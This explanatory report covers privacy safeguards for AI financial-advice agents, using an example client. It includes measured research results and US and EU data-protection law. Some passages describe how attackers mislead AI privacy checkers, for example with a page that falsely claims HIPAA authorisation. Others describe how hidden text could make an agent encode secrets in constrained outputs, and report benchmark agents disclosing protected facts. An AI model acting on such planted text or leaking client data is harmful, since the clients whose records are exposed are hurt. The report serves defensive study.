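| Recommendation | Sell $52,000 of stocks | Target of 65% in stocks after the cash reserve; sell AMOUNT_1 from RETIREMENT_1 |

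The 65% stays exact because the model no longer produces it. The model explains the recommendation and answers Ana's questions, and the software fills in the dollar amount before she reads the reply. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which a cloud model writes the calculation as code for disguised numbers, and the user's own computer runs that code on the true ones.

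The result would be less certain if the firm let the model choose the stock share from the ranges. *One Size Fits None* found that a client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most models' recommendations. The rewritten request could include that answer unchanged. But in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, all three models gave higher risk scores when the researchers described a wealthier investor. A label such as "$150,000–$200,000" could therefore change the model's answer, even though the formula doesn't use total wealth.

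The bank could also score the client's risk quiz itself and send the adviser the result instead of the answers. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (Watanabe and Uchikoshi, 2025) rebuilds a Japanese Bankers Association quiz that sorts people into four risk categories using ten questions with three options each. The adviser receives one of four categories rather than one of 59,049 possible sets of answers. It also receives a zero-knowledge proof, which lets it verify cryptographically that the bank followed the agreed scoring rules without seeing the answers. Creating the proof took 68 seconds on an ordinary server and 1.45 seconds on a graphics chip, and checking it took 0.02 seconds. The proof can't show that the client answered truthfully.

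### What still identifies her

A profile without a name can still be unique. If a firm used 12 bands for age, 8 for salary, 8 for investments, 6 for mortgages and 10 for monthly spending, there would be 46,080 possible combinations. If the 250,000 customers of Robinhood Strategies were spread evenly, each combination would describe about five people. Adding eight bands for future cash needs would bring the average below one. Real customers bunch together, so many would share a combination with others, but someone with an unusual combination would be the only person who had it. A person who already knew roughly what Ana earns and owes could then recognise her, as in the study of coded card purchases.

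The firm can fix this by sending the model fewer fields once its software has made the calculation. If the model received only Ana's age band and mortgage band with the recommendation, there would be 72 combinations and about 3,500 customers in each.

Some ways of disguising data also give less protection when requests are repeated. Li and colleagues studied small businesses that ask a cloud model about confidential prices and costs, using invented firms so that they could check an attacker's guesses. Multiplying every dollar amount by the same secret number exposed every profit margin, because ratios stay the same. A better method replaced the numbers with others in the same order. From one request, an attacker who knew typical margins in the industry could estimate 25.0% of the firms' margins to within five percentage points, barely better than guessing. After 16 requests about the same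 figures, each with a new secret, the attacker could estimate 59.4% that closely.

Each new secret gives the attacker another independent measurement to combine with the rest. When the software reused a single secret, the share of margins the same attacker recovered was 29.4 percentage points lower. If Ana asks for a portfolio check every month, her firm should send the same range until her balance moves outside it, rather than a newly randomised balance each time.

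Ana's own words are harder to disguise than her balances. For *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 passages that point to a person or organisation without ordinary identifiers, such as one about a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. After redaction, at least a fragment of the identifying phrase remained in 95% of cases. Their strongest combination of methods, which answered easy requests on the user's computer and redacted and rephrased the rest, still left fragments in 44%. The measure is strict, since a fragment could be as short as four characters. But if Ana writes that she runs the only bakery in her town and starts treatment in March, deleting her name won't hide who she is.

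### How much the software misses

Redaction is easiest in a database because each column has a label, but people still disagree about which columns are personal. In *PseuDRAGON*, Hong, An and colleagues (2026) asked eight current or former staff of two Korean financial institutes to judge 92 columns from payment tables, 32 of which identified a customer. Individual staff found between 59% and 100% of the 32. One of these columns, a cash-management service number, looked like an internal code but was unique to a single customer. A language model running on the institution's own network found 29 of the 32 at its first attempt. The study classed balances and dates as not personal, so they would stay readable, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that linking such records to other data can identify people again.

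Removing personal details from free text, such as an adviser's meeting notes, requires software that can detect them. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 100 invented résumés. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the personal details but missed every referee's name, because those names weren't supplied in advance and fit no pattern. Adding a small model that recognises names raised this to 100% and took about 13 milliseconds, on a request that lasts more than nine seconds. The perfect score probably overstates how well the method works, since all the résumés had the same layout and drew on a short list of names. In Ana's file, the equivalent of a referee is a doctor or friend mentioned once in the adviser's notes.

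Personal details are much harder to mask in financial documents. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can run on their own computer to mask names, addresses, account numbers and other personal details. OpenAI reports that the filter found 98% of these on a standard benchmark, but Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured 49% on English financial documents. The filter tended to miss details in running text, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits, and account numbers and dates were among its weakest types.

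Larger models didn't solve the problem. On a score that also penalises false alarms, GPT-4o got 0.576 on the financial documents, against 0.554 for Privacy Filter and 0.388 for Microsoft's widely used Presidio. Training on financial documents helped more. An older, smaller model reached 0.676 after Uppala trained it on 500 labelled examples, and 0.855 with the full training set. An advice firm would therefore do better to train a detector on its own paperwork than to rely on the advertised score of an off-the-shelf one. OpenAI itself warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool and recommends human review in financial work.

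Detectors also differ on items that should be easy to find. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports that its own model found 98.6% of credit-card numbers, while NVIDIA's found 70.7% at the same low false-alarm rate.

Some of the error has no technical fix, because people don't agree on what to hide. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people redacted documents by hand. They removed 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered private in any context, but only 47.7% of those that depend on context, such as a clinic's name on a bank statement. Some participants hid nearly all of the context-dependent items, while others hid hardly any. No detector can work out from the page what Ana wants to hide, but a firm can ask her. On the 200 documents in the full test, the largest models averaged 0.71 out of 1 and Privacy Filter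 0.58.

### What the answers lose

Deleting personal details usually does little harm to an answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, looked for the least information that would keep a model's answers as good as before. In everyday chats, GPT-5's answers stayed as good with 85.7% of the sensitive details deleted and another 8.6% generalised. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, only 19.3% could be deleted. Deletion also protected details better than generalising them did. Attackers guessed 3% to 8% of deleted details from the surrounding text, and 6% to 15% of generalised ones.

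This is a best case that a live service can't easily reach. Zhou and colleagues found the minimum by trial and error, comparing each answer with the answer to the full request, so the model had already received everything. When asked to predict what they would need, the models tended to ask for too much. That is a good reason to choose what Ana's agent receives with a fixed rule, such as sending only facts that could change the recommended stock share. The tests covered general chats and medical and legal questions, but not portfolios.

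Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* that removing financial details made answers worse when the user wanted a problem solved, but slightly improved answers to simple requests for information. Ana can't ask whether to sell $52,000 of stocks without giving someone some figure.

Replacing a detail with an invented one is riskier than leaving it blank. In problem solving, a dummy financial figure did better than a blank because the model could still show the right method. In tasks that depended on health facts, invented facts did far worse than blanks because the model reasoned from a false premise. If the software sent a made-up salary, Ana might get a well-argued recommendation that doesn't fit her finances.

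Liu and colleagues also trained a small model to remove sensitive statements on the user's own computer. It found 72.7% of them. In its strictest mode, 40.5% of them still reached the cloud model. In its most permissive mode, a judge rated 86.8% of the answers at least as good as the originals.

Redaction software can mistake numbers such as account balances for identifiers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts that a company had already redacted. About two-thirds of the 4,648 redacted messages had lost something that wasn't personal, and the software had still missed 159 names. In financial advice, masking an interest rate could be worse than leaving a name visible. *Redakto* (2026) found that redacted legal and medical texts scored about as well as the originals, so the damage depends on how much of a text's meaning is in its numbers.

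### Where the model runs

If the model runs on Ana's own phone or laptop, no AI company receives her request, and she has to trust only the device and the app. Small models are weaker, but the fixed formula has already done the difficult calculation for Ana. In Agyemang and colleagues' tests, a small local model classified 94% of requests full of personal details as ones it could answer, but only 38% of requests about computer code. An agent that runs locally can still disclose her data if it searches the web.

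A firm can also run a larger model itself. The Korean model that labelled columns had 120 billion parameters and ran on a single high-end chip in a network cut off from the internet. Ana must then trust the firm's staff and security, as she already does.

Hardware-isolated processing lets a firm use someone else's servers without the operator seeing the data. The model runs inside a sealed part of the chip, and the chip signs a statement of which software is running there. Ana's device or her adviser's system checks that statement before sending anything. The answers are as good as they would be on an ordinary server, but the method costs more. Ana must trust the chip's maker and whoever checked the software, and Agyemang and colleagues warn that the method doesn't stop attackers who infer data from side effects such as the chip's timing. The model also still reads her full request, so an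 agent could still send too much of her data to a fund search.

Agyemang and colleagues name Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA as having the most mature products. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for Apple's devices, Microsoft's Azure rents isolated servers to companies, and NVIDIA builds isolation into its chips. A client can benefit only if her adviser or app has built on these products.

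Encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it would remove the need to trust the server. For large models, it is still 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary processing, so an answer that normally takes one second would take about three hours to a day.

### Learning from many clients

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two client files that differ in only one client's record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one file as with the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so a reader of the result can learn little about what any one client's record says.

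The usual method adds random noise, whose typical size, or scale, is:

scale = (most that one person can change the result) / ε

Suppose a firm publishes the average stock share of 1,000 clients. Each share lies between 0 and 1, so one client can change the average by at most 0.001. At ε = 0.5, the noise has scale 0.002. If the true average is 61%, the published figure would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, and by less than 0.6 points 95% of the time. The figure remains useful, and the noise protects Ana even from someone who knows the other 999 shares.

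If the firm tried to hide Ana's own share in the same way, she alone could change the result from 0 to 1. The noise scale would therefore be 1 / 0.5 = 2, on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. With a true share of 65%, the noisy result would fall outside the possible range 78% of the time. If software moved those results to the nearest possible value, it would put her entirely in stocks 42% of the time and entirely out of them 36% of the time. Reducing the typical error to 5 percentage points would take ε = 20, which gives practically no protection because it allows a result to be 485 million times as likely with one record as with another.

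Better engineering won't remove this conflict, because personal advice has to depend on the person's record. But differential privacy can protect Ana while her firm learns from all its clients, for instance how often people in their fifties sell after a crash. That knowledge could improve the advice she gets.

Even then, the privacy losses add up. If the firm published its average every month at ε = 0.5, the total for the year could reach 6, and the factor would rise from 1.65 to about 400. Keeping the year's total at 0.5 would raise each month's noise to 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. Lahjouji and Colaco consider this accounting an open problem for agents, which may send many queries in a single session.

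Some tools apply the idea to the words of a request. Agyemang and colleagues randomly swapped about 1.8% of words for similar ones, but the swaps rarely changed the words that mattered. Personal details leaked slightly more often than with redaction alone (17.6% against 15.3%).

Federated learning also limits exposure only during training. Each bank or device trains a shared model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Several brokers could train a model this way to recognize clients who tend to panic, without pooling their files. Developers often add differential privacy because the changes can themselves reveal records. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han, 2019) showed that training images and text can be reconstructed from them. To answer Ana's question, the finished model still needs her figures,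 and whoever runs it receives them.

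## Controlling where the agent can send data

Even after a firm filters Ana's file, the agent still needs some of it, such as the $28,800 she expects to pay the clinic. Any message, search or order it then writes could repeat what it has read. The firm can tell the model to be careful, have another model check what it writes, restrict the agent's tool calls, or track each fact from its source to its destination. Safeguards that rely less on a model's judgement are generally stronger.

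### Instructions and checking models

A privacy instruction is easy to add to the prompt but reduces disclosure only slightly. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested five models on 389 tasks in working email, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. With no safeguard, the agents disclosed at least one protected fact in 46.8% of tasks. A general instruction to protect privacy lowered that to 43.0%. With specific rules, such as sharing only what the task needs, the rate averaged 40.7% across four of the models. Staab and colleagues found similarly small effects.

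A second model can check messages before they leave. In Wang and Zhang's version, the checker reads what the tools return and lists the private facts, using the five elements of contextual integrity. When the agent tries to send something, it lets each fact through, makes it vaguer or blocks it. This cut leaks to 17.8% of tasks, while the average helpfulness score went from 2.60 to 2.59 out of 3. When the checker looked only for details that identify people, the leak rate was 26.5%. This narrower checker could remove Ana's account number but leave in a remark about her treatment.

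The choice of checker affected leak rates more than the choice of agent did. Two agents' leak rates differed by 22.7 points without protection, but by only 1.6 points when both used the same checker. A firm could therefore reduce leaks by upgrading the checker alone.

The checker still missed 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents read, and it can't assess a fact it hasn't listed. It also lets messages through if it fails, so Wang and Zhang advise against relying on it to stop an attacker who could make it fail. Three AI judges scored the leaks, and nobody has yet compared their verdicts with human ones.

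Attackers can also mislead a checker that reads what they write. When Shim and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attacker's page described the disclosure as treatment coordination under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The checker accepted this and approved the disclosure. Ana's former spouse could similarly put "For disclosure under the court's order" at the top of a shared document.

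### Filters on tool calls

A filter is ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools. It can limit which tools the agent calls, who receives its messages and what a request may contain. Limiting the contents of requests can be very effective. For example, if the fund search accepts only a type of fund, a maximum fee and a target year instead of free text, the agent has no field where it could enter Ana's illness.

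Emails and meeting notes need free text, so a filter has to search them for private details. It can find the clinic's name, but not a remark that Ana "has heavy bills until 2030". Most of the leaks detected in AgentLeak were paraphrases like this.

A filter that checks only the request also can't determine where a number came from. $28,800 could be Ana's clinic costs or the price of a bond. Sometimes the private data isn't in the request. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. The request looks harmless, so the filter needs information in advance about what the tool will read.

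### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control means labelling data by sensitivity and having ordinary software, not the model, block transfers that the labels forbid. A simple version for Ana would use three labels, HEALTH for her illness, BALANCE for her accounts and GOAL for her plans. The firm decides which labels each recipient may receive.

| Recipient | Labels it may receive |
|---|---|
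| Bond-price search | None |
| Fund-research service | GOAL |
| Tax software | GOAL, BALANCE |
| Broker's order system | GOAL, BALANCE |
| Ana and her adviser | GOAL, BALANCE, HEALTH |

When Ana asks about her risk, the process could run as follows.

1. The agent asks for her file. The software attaches the labels according to where each fact is stored, and the model cannot change them.
2. The agent searches for the price of five-year US government bonds. The search uses none of her data, so it has no label and passes.
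3. The agent searches for "low-risk funds for someone in cancer treatment". The text comes from a HEALTH fact, which the fund service may not receive, so the software blocks it.
4. The agent tries "low-risk funds for someone with heavy bills until 2030". The wording is vaguer, but the source is the same, so the software blocks this too.
5. The agent searches for cautious funds with a target year of 2039. Only her retirement date went into the search, so it has the label GOAL and passes.

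Text drawn from several facts inherits all their labels. A note that combines Ana's illness with her balances has both the HEALTH and BALANCE labels, and only Ana and her adviser may receive it.

It is hard to know which facts influenced a piece of text. The cautious method assumes that everything a model writes after reading a fact depends on it. Under that rule, the bond search is allowed only if the agent runs it before opening the clinic payments. Her illness might be why the agent chose five-year bonds, so the restriction is less excessive than it seems. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that harm can come from what influenced an action as well as from its content.

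A more precise method has the agent write a plan before it sees any values. The plan might tell the software to look up the retirement date, search for funds with that target year, and then look up the clinic costs. Because the software fills in the values, it can track that only the retirement date went into the search. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that works this way. GAAP also labels actions that depend on a private fact. If the plan tells the agent to contact an annuity company only if Ana is ill, the contact would reveal her illness whatever the message contained, so GAAP gives the contact the same label as the illness.

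GAAP also treats the company that runs the model as a recipient, so information about Ana's illness can't reach the model unless she allows it. She gives or refuses permission for each fact and recipient, and GAAP stores her answer, so a new user would face many questions at first and fewer over time.

### Why labels spread

Suppose an agent following the cautious method makes ten tool calls for Ana, and the third reads her clinic payments. That call and the seven after it, 80% of the total, would have the HEALTH label. If the agent read the payments last, only 10% would have it. Her trade order usually comes near the end, so the software would block the action she was waiting for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this spread of labels "label explosion" and warns that labels become useless once every piece of data has all of them.

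Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far better design can slow the spread of sensitive labels. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided each task's calls among several agents and counted the calls that ended up labeled sensitive. Labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly, because a message passed through a third agent adds its labels to that agent too. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the share of calls labeled sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator than in the ideal arrangement.

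Limiting sensitive calls to a few agents also helped, such as by having a dedicated banking agent read the accounts. Using more agents helped too, but it adds connections to monitor. Five agents that can all contact each other have 10 connections, and 20 have 190.

Labels kept spreading even in the ideal arrangement. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation used no language model, so it can't predict how many of Ana's requests would fail.

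#### A trusted step that removes labels

For Ana, the trusted step could be a short program that reads her expected clinic costs and returns only "cash needed within five years: $25,000–$30,000". The firm decides in advance to label this result GOAL instead of HEALTH. The agent can then work out that she should sell $52,000 of stocks, and the broker's system will accept the order.

A fixed program can't read a doctor's letter, so in APPA the main agent can create a temporary copy of itself to read it. The copy replies in a format set beforehand, such as one of eight cost ranges. Software checks the format, and the copy's working text never reaches the main agent. The firm still has to decide whether the main agent may use the reply without the HEALTH label.

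A strict format limits how much information can get out, but the answer can still be false or harmful. Text hidden in the letter could make the copy that reads it choose ranges that encode a message. Ten choices among eight ranges allow about a billion combinations, enough to encode any six-letter word, such as "cancer". A fixed program is safer where it can do the job.

### The September 2026 test

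FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, combines labels with a checking model. The firm first registers each private record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Ordinary software then intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. It always allows sharing with recipients the owner trusts and never with those she has blocked. For anyone else, it passes the proposed text and the protected records to a separate model, which doesn't see the conversation and can answer only "safe" or "blocked". The agent can also ask the owner for permission.

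Attackers therefore can't avoid the check by disguising a request as routine paperwork. But a model still determines whether the text reveals anything, so FlowSeal's mathematical guarantee holds only when the model is correct.

The main test had 105 scenarios, each run three times in simulated applications. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and another model judged the leaks. The baseline was the strict consent-checking prompt that the new attacks had defeated.

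| Attack | Private items leaked with strict prompt | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document to fill in | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Records to clean up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in separate places | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The paper's text gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the last attack, but the reduction is large either way. In tests with older attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%. Under the shared-document attack, it leaked 1.9% with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

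Shim and colleagues also tested the defences on harmless tasks that required no private data, such as giving general advice. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of them, while five other defences completed between 25.1% and 75.9%. They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | Items leaked (shared-document attack) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
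| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| No privacy guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Checker replaced by a rule that blocks everything | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker replaced by a rule that allows everything | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Interception reduced task completion by about nine percentage points and prevented nearly all the leaks. The 0% figure comes from a test in which nothing could remove the labels. Every recipient was unknown and the data owners never answered requests for permission, so the software blocked every reply.

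After the owner agreed to a disclosure, FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the items, while four of the other defences shared between 61.0% and 85.6%. It asked for permission less often, so many approved disclosures never happened. If Ana wanted her agent to send her income to a mortgage lender, she might have to send it herself.

FlowSeal protects only what the firm has registered, and in one test it released a health detail missing from the register. The tests also excluded prompt injection, which is a serious threat to an agent that reads the news. The checker receives the full text of the protected records, so if an outside company runs it, that company repeatedly receives Ana's diagnosis. An advice firm would do better to run the checker on its own computers.

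### Results from comparable systems

APPA's tests did include hostile text in the material the agent reads. Kravchenko and colleagues ran it with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the 1,320 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.25%, but they reused the same 44 tasks, so the rate could be higher.

On 20 simulated office workflows, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks. Versions with permissive rules completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of their runs. On the other 24 tasks, APPA completed between 64.2% and 76.7%. Much of APPA's usefulness comes from giving the agent other ways to proceed when a request is blocked. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the temporary copies cut completion of the office workflows to 56.5%, and removing the suggestions for resolving a blocked request cut it to 35.0%.

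APPA also did better than two versions of FIDES, an earlier system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). This is weak evidence against FIDES because Kravchenko and colleagues configured those versions themselves, with rules that did not cover much of what the office workflows tested.

Stanley and colleagues report that GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in their tests and reduced task success by at most 10%. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that its system completed about twice as many tasks as an older one, CaMeL, when both enforced their rules. How much usefulness is lost seems to depend heavily on the system's design. None of these tests used real clients' financial records.

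### Leaks pieced together over time

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. They claim it is the only one that covers leaks pieced together across several steps as well as private facts that an outsider infers over a session. But in their own table, five other kinds of safeguard, including differential privacy and human oversight, are rated as at least partly covering both problems. The claim holds only if "covers" means being a main defence against both.

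Labels help when an outsider combines information from several searches. Suppose Ana's agent mentions heavy bills in one search, a four-year period in the next and a possible early retirement in a third. Each search seems harmless, but together they suggest a serious illness. If all three facts come from her medical records, each search has the HEALTH label, and the software blocks it.

The protection weakens once a trusted step removes the label. The software may then approve each search separately, and the labels don't record how much the recipient already knows. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might split one fact across several messages that each pass the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much each output reveals, which could allow the software to keep a running total of what has been revealed.

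The same choice arises with inference. FlowSeal stopped nearly all of the record-cleanup attack, which relies on inference. But outsiders can also infer private facts from an agent's ordinary choices, as UMPeek does. To prevent this, a strict system would have to block even the agent's refusal of a five-year bond. Lahjouji and Colaco's claim is therefore strongest for systems that never release anything derived from private data, but those systems can do little for a client. A system that Ana could use would reduce both kinds of leak without eliminating either.

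### What the order reveals

Ana's broker has to know which account to trade in, what to sell and how much. Selling $52,000 leaves her with $98,000 in stocks. If the broker knows her risk score calls for 65% in stocks, it can divide $98,000 by 0.65 to get about $151,000, the amount that the 65% applies to. She has $180,000, so the broker can infer that she has set aside about $29,000 for something. Labels can't prevent this inference, because the order has to reflect her cash needs to be correct.

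The sender's software also cannot control what the recipient does with the data. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system of this kind and explicitly does not claim to control a recipient after delivery. If the broker passes Ana's order history to a marketing company, her agent's labels do not go with it.

### Separating clients and limiting memory

An agent that serves several clients at once can mix up their data even if no outsider interferes. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several users, treats a single shared agent as always exposed, because its working text contains facts that some of the users should not see. An advice firm should start a separate session and memory for each client. The database should use the client's login to select which file to open, because a model could make a mistake or be misled.

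Labels can protect client data in staff tools that need access to several clients' records. In FIDES, a label can be the set of people allowed to read something, and text that combines several sources can be read only by people allowed to read all of them. If Ana and her former spouse have the same adviser, each one's notes are open to that person and the adviser, so only the adviser may read a summary that draws on both.

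Memory can bring old restrictions into new tasks. If the agent loads a note about Ana's illness at the start of every session, the cautious method puts the HEALTH label on everything the agent writes. Storing "needs $25,000–$30,000 in cash by 2031" instead avoids this, and the firm can set that note to expire in 2031. Lahjouji and Colaco found no safeguard that deletes data already written to an agent's memory or search index, so leaving the diagnosis out is much easier than removing it later.

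### Logs that don't copy the profile

A reviewer who wants to know why an agent sold Ana's stocks needs to see the information the agent had at the time. The firm could keep one dated copy of each version of her profile in its client records and have the log refer to it. Copying the whole profile into the log with every order would create more copies to protect. An entry might record the time, the recipient, the labels, the rule that allowed the transfer, whether Ana approved the order, and "profile version 7". A reviewer with permission could open version 7, while a monitoring company would see only the reference. The firm must then keep old versions for as long as the log entries that refer to them.

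GAAP keeps a similar record of which private facts went to which service. It uses the record to label the services' replies, since a confirmation from a mortgage lender may repeat the income Ana supplied. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that releases a user's data only after recording a declaration of the disclosure. A separate protected server keeps those declarations, so a fault in the agent's software can't easily erase them.

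Even a short log can reveal private information. Anyone who reads that the software blocked a HEALTH transfer can infer that Ana's file contains health information, so the firm should replace label names with codes in the copies that suppliers see. Some firms might store a digital fingerprint of each fact to prove later what the agent sent. But anyone could identify a salary from an ordinary fingerprint by trying every likely figure, so the firm needs to compute fingerprints with a secret key.

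The model's written reasoning is the hardest part of the record to shorten, because it may mention a client's illness anywhere. A firm could store the reasoning separately, let only investigators open it, and, if its record-keeping rules permit, delete it sooner than the rest.

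## What data-protection law requires

Some firms will choose to filter client data and control where their agents send it, and the law sets a minimum for the rest. In the United States, that minimum depends mainly on what kind of company holds the data, so Ana's broker and OpenAI can have different duties for the same account records. European law covers both companies because it applies to almost anyone who handles personal data for more than private purposes.

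Ana lives in the US. If she lived in Dublin, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover her data, and in London, the version that the UK kept after leaving the EU would.

### Security and breach notice

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires US financial companies to protect customers' information and leaves the detailed rules to several regulators. The SEC's *Regulation S–P* (2024) covers brokers, funds and SEC-registered investment advisers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers many other financial companies. These include private funds and advisers exempt from registering with the SEC, according to Seward & Kissel's *90-Day Warning*.

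The SEC amended Regulation S-P in 2024. Under the eCFR's *Procedures to safeguard customer information*, a firm must have a written plan for detecting, containing and recovering from unauthorised access. It must notify affected clients within 30 days of learning of a breach, unless it investigates and finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is not reasonably likely. It must also oversee its suppliers so that they report breaches to it within 72 hours.

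If the firm can't tell whose files an intruder opened, it must notify everyone whose sensitive information was in the system, except people it can reasonably rule out. This gives firms a reason to separate clients' data and keep good logs. A service that kept notes on 250,000 customers in one agent memory could have to notify all of them after a single intrusion.

If an AI company that works for Ana's adviser discovers a breach on 1 March, it should tell the firm by 4 March, and the firm then has until 3 April to tell Ana. She could wait 33 days even if everyone met the deadlines, and longer if the AI company was slow to notice the breach.

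Larger firms had to comply by 3 December 2025 and smaller ones, including advisers managing less than $1.5 billion, by 3 June 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. SEC Regulation S-P* (2026). The SEC refused trade associations' request for a delay, Mondaq reports. The Betterment break-in came about five weeks after the first deadline.

The duty to notify clients covers only "sensitive" information. The rule defines this as information whose exposure is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm or inconvenience, but its examples are mostly facts that help a thief impersonate someone, such as a Social Security number, or an account number with a security code. A leaked note that Ana may stop work early because of cancer treatment could meet the definition even though it is unlike these examples. But the firm makes that judgement first, and it could decide that the note doesn't qualify.

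| Rule | Who must give notice | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation S-P | SEC-regulated brokers, funds and advisers | Affected clients | 30 days after learning of the breach |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Other financial companies the FTC supervises | The FTC, if the breach involves at least 500 consumers | 30 days after discovery |
| GDPR, EU and UK versions | The organisation responsible for the data | The data-protection regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
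| GDPR, EU and UK versions | The organisation responsible for the data | The people affected, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |

The GDPR counts accidental disclosure as a breach, so an agent that emailed Ana's file to the wrong person would cause one even without an attacker. A breach involving health data is more likely to pose a high risk to the person concerned, so a firm in Dublin would find it harder than a US firm to justify not telling Ana about the leaked note.

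### When the client sends the data herself

Regulation S-P does not bind an AI company that Ana connects to her own accounts. The rule defines a service provider as one that receives customer information by providing services "directly to a covered institution", meaning a firm the rule regulates. A company that runs a model for her adviser's firm fits that definition, but OpenAI doesn't when it analyses her accounts at her request, because it is serving her. The broker's duties don't extend to OpenAI's copy of her data, because OpenAI doesn't hold it for the broker.

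If an adviser pastes her notes into a personal ChatGPT account, the contract is with her and not the firm. OpenAI could argue that it isn't the firm's service provider and owes it no 72-hour warning. The firm would still be responsible for letting the notes leave its systems. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* recommends keeping an inventory of suppliers and the data each one can access, but a personal account would be missing from it.

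Whether the Safeguards Rule covers a supplier also depends on whom the supplier serves. According to RV News, a trade publication for recreational-vehicle dealers, a service provider must provide services to the financial institution, and the FTC declined to change this definition when it last amended the rule. OpenAI could also fall under the rule if it is itself a financial institution.

Whether the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers a company depends more on its activities than on its licence. Covered activities include giving investment advice and processing financial data, and the Safeguards Rule names investment advisory companies as an example of a covered business. A product that reads a client's holdings and tells her whether she is taking too much risk arguably does both. But the rule covers only companies "significantly engaged" in financial activities. An AI company could argue that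 it sells a general assistant, that most users never connect an account, and that the answers are information rather than advice. The case for coverage is stronger for a dedicated finance feature than for an ordinary chat where someone types a balance. The FTC does not appear to have settled the question.

The Safeguards Rule imposes fairly specific duties on the companies it covers. They generally have to encrypt customer information, require a second login step, oversee suppliers and keep a written incident plan. They must normally dispose of the information within two years of last using it to serve the customer. Plaid is probably covered, whether or not OpenAI is, because processing financial data is central to Plaid's business.

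Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told The Record that ChatGPT's finance feature doesn't meet the privacy obligations that professional advisers have to their clients. Her claim is right for Regulation S-P. Whether it is also right for the Safeguards Rule depends on what counts as a financial institution, which is unsettled.

Other US laws apply in any case. State laws require companies to report certain breaches, though many focus on identity numbers and login details. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, so a company that promised to delete synced data within 30 days and kept it could face a case. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke a promise. They reportedly sought documents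 including the companies' privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

California's privacy law gives residents rights to see and delete their data, but it exempts information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers. If a court ruled that OpenAI was a financial institution, a Californian could gain the protection of the Safeguards Rule but lose the right to have the same data deleted.

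### Limits on using the data

US financial law does more to secure Ana's data than to limit its use. A broker must describe its sharing practices and generally let her opt out before it gives her information to unaffiliated companies. But Counsel Stack's index of Regulation S-P lists exceptions for service providers, joint marketing and servicing transactions, and another exception covers sharing at the customer's direction. Ana can't opt out of her broker's use of an AI supplier, and these rules don't require the broker to send the supplier only the fields it needs.

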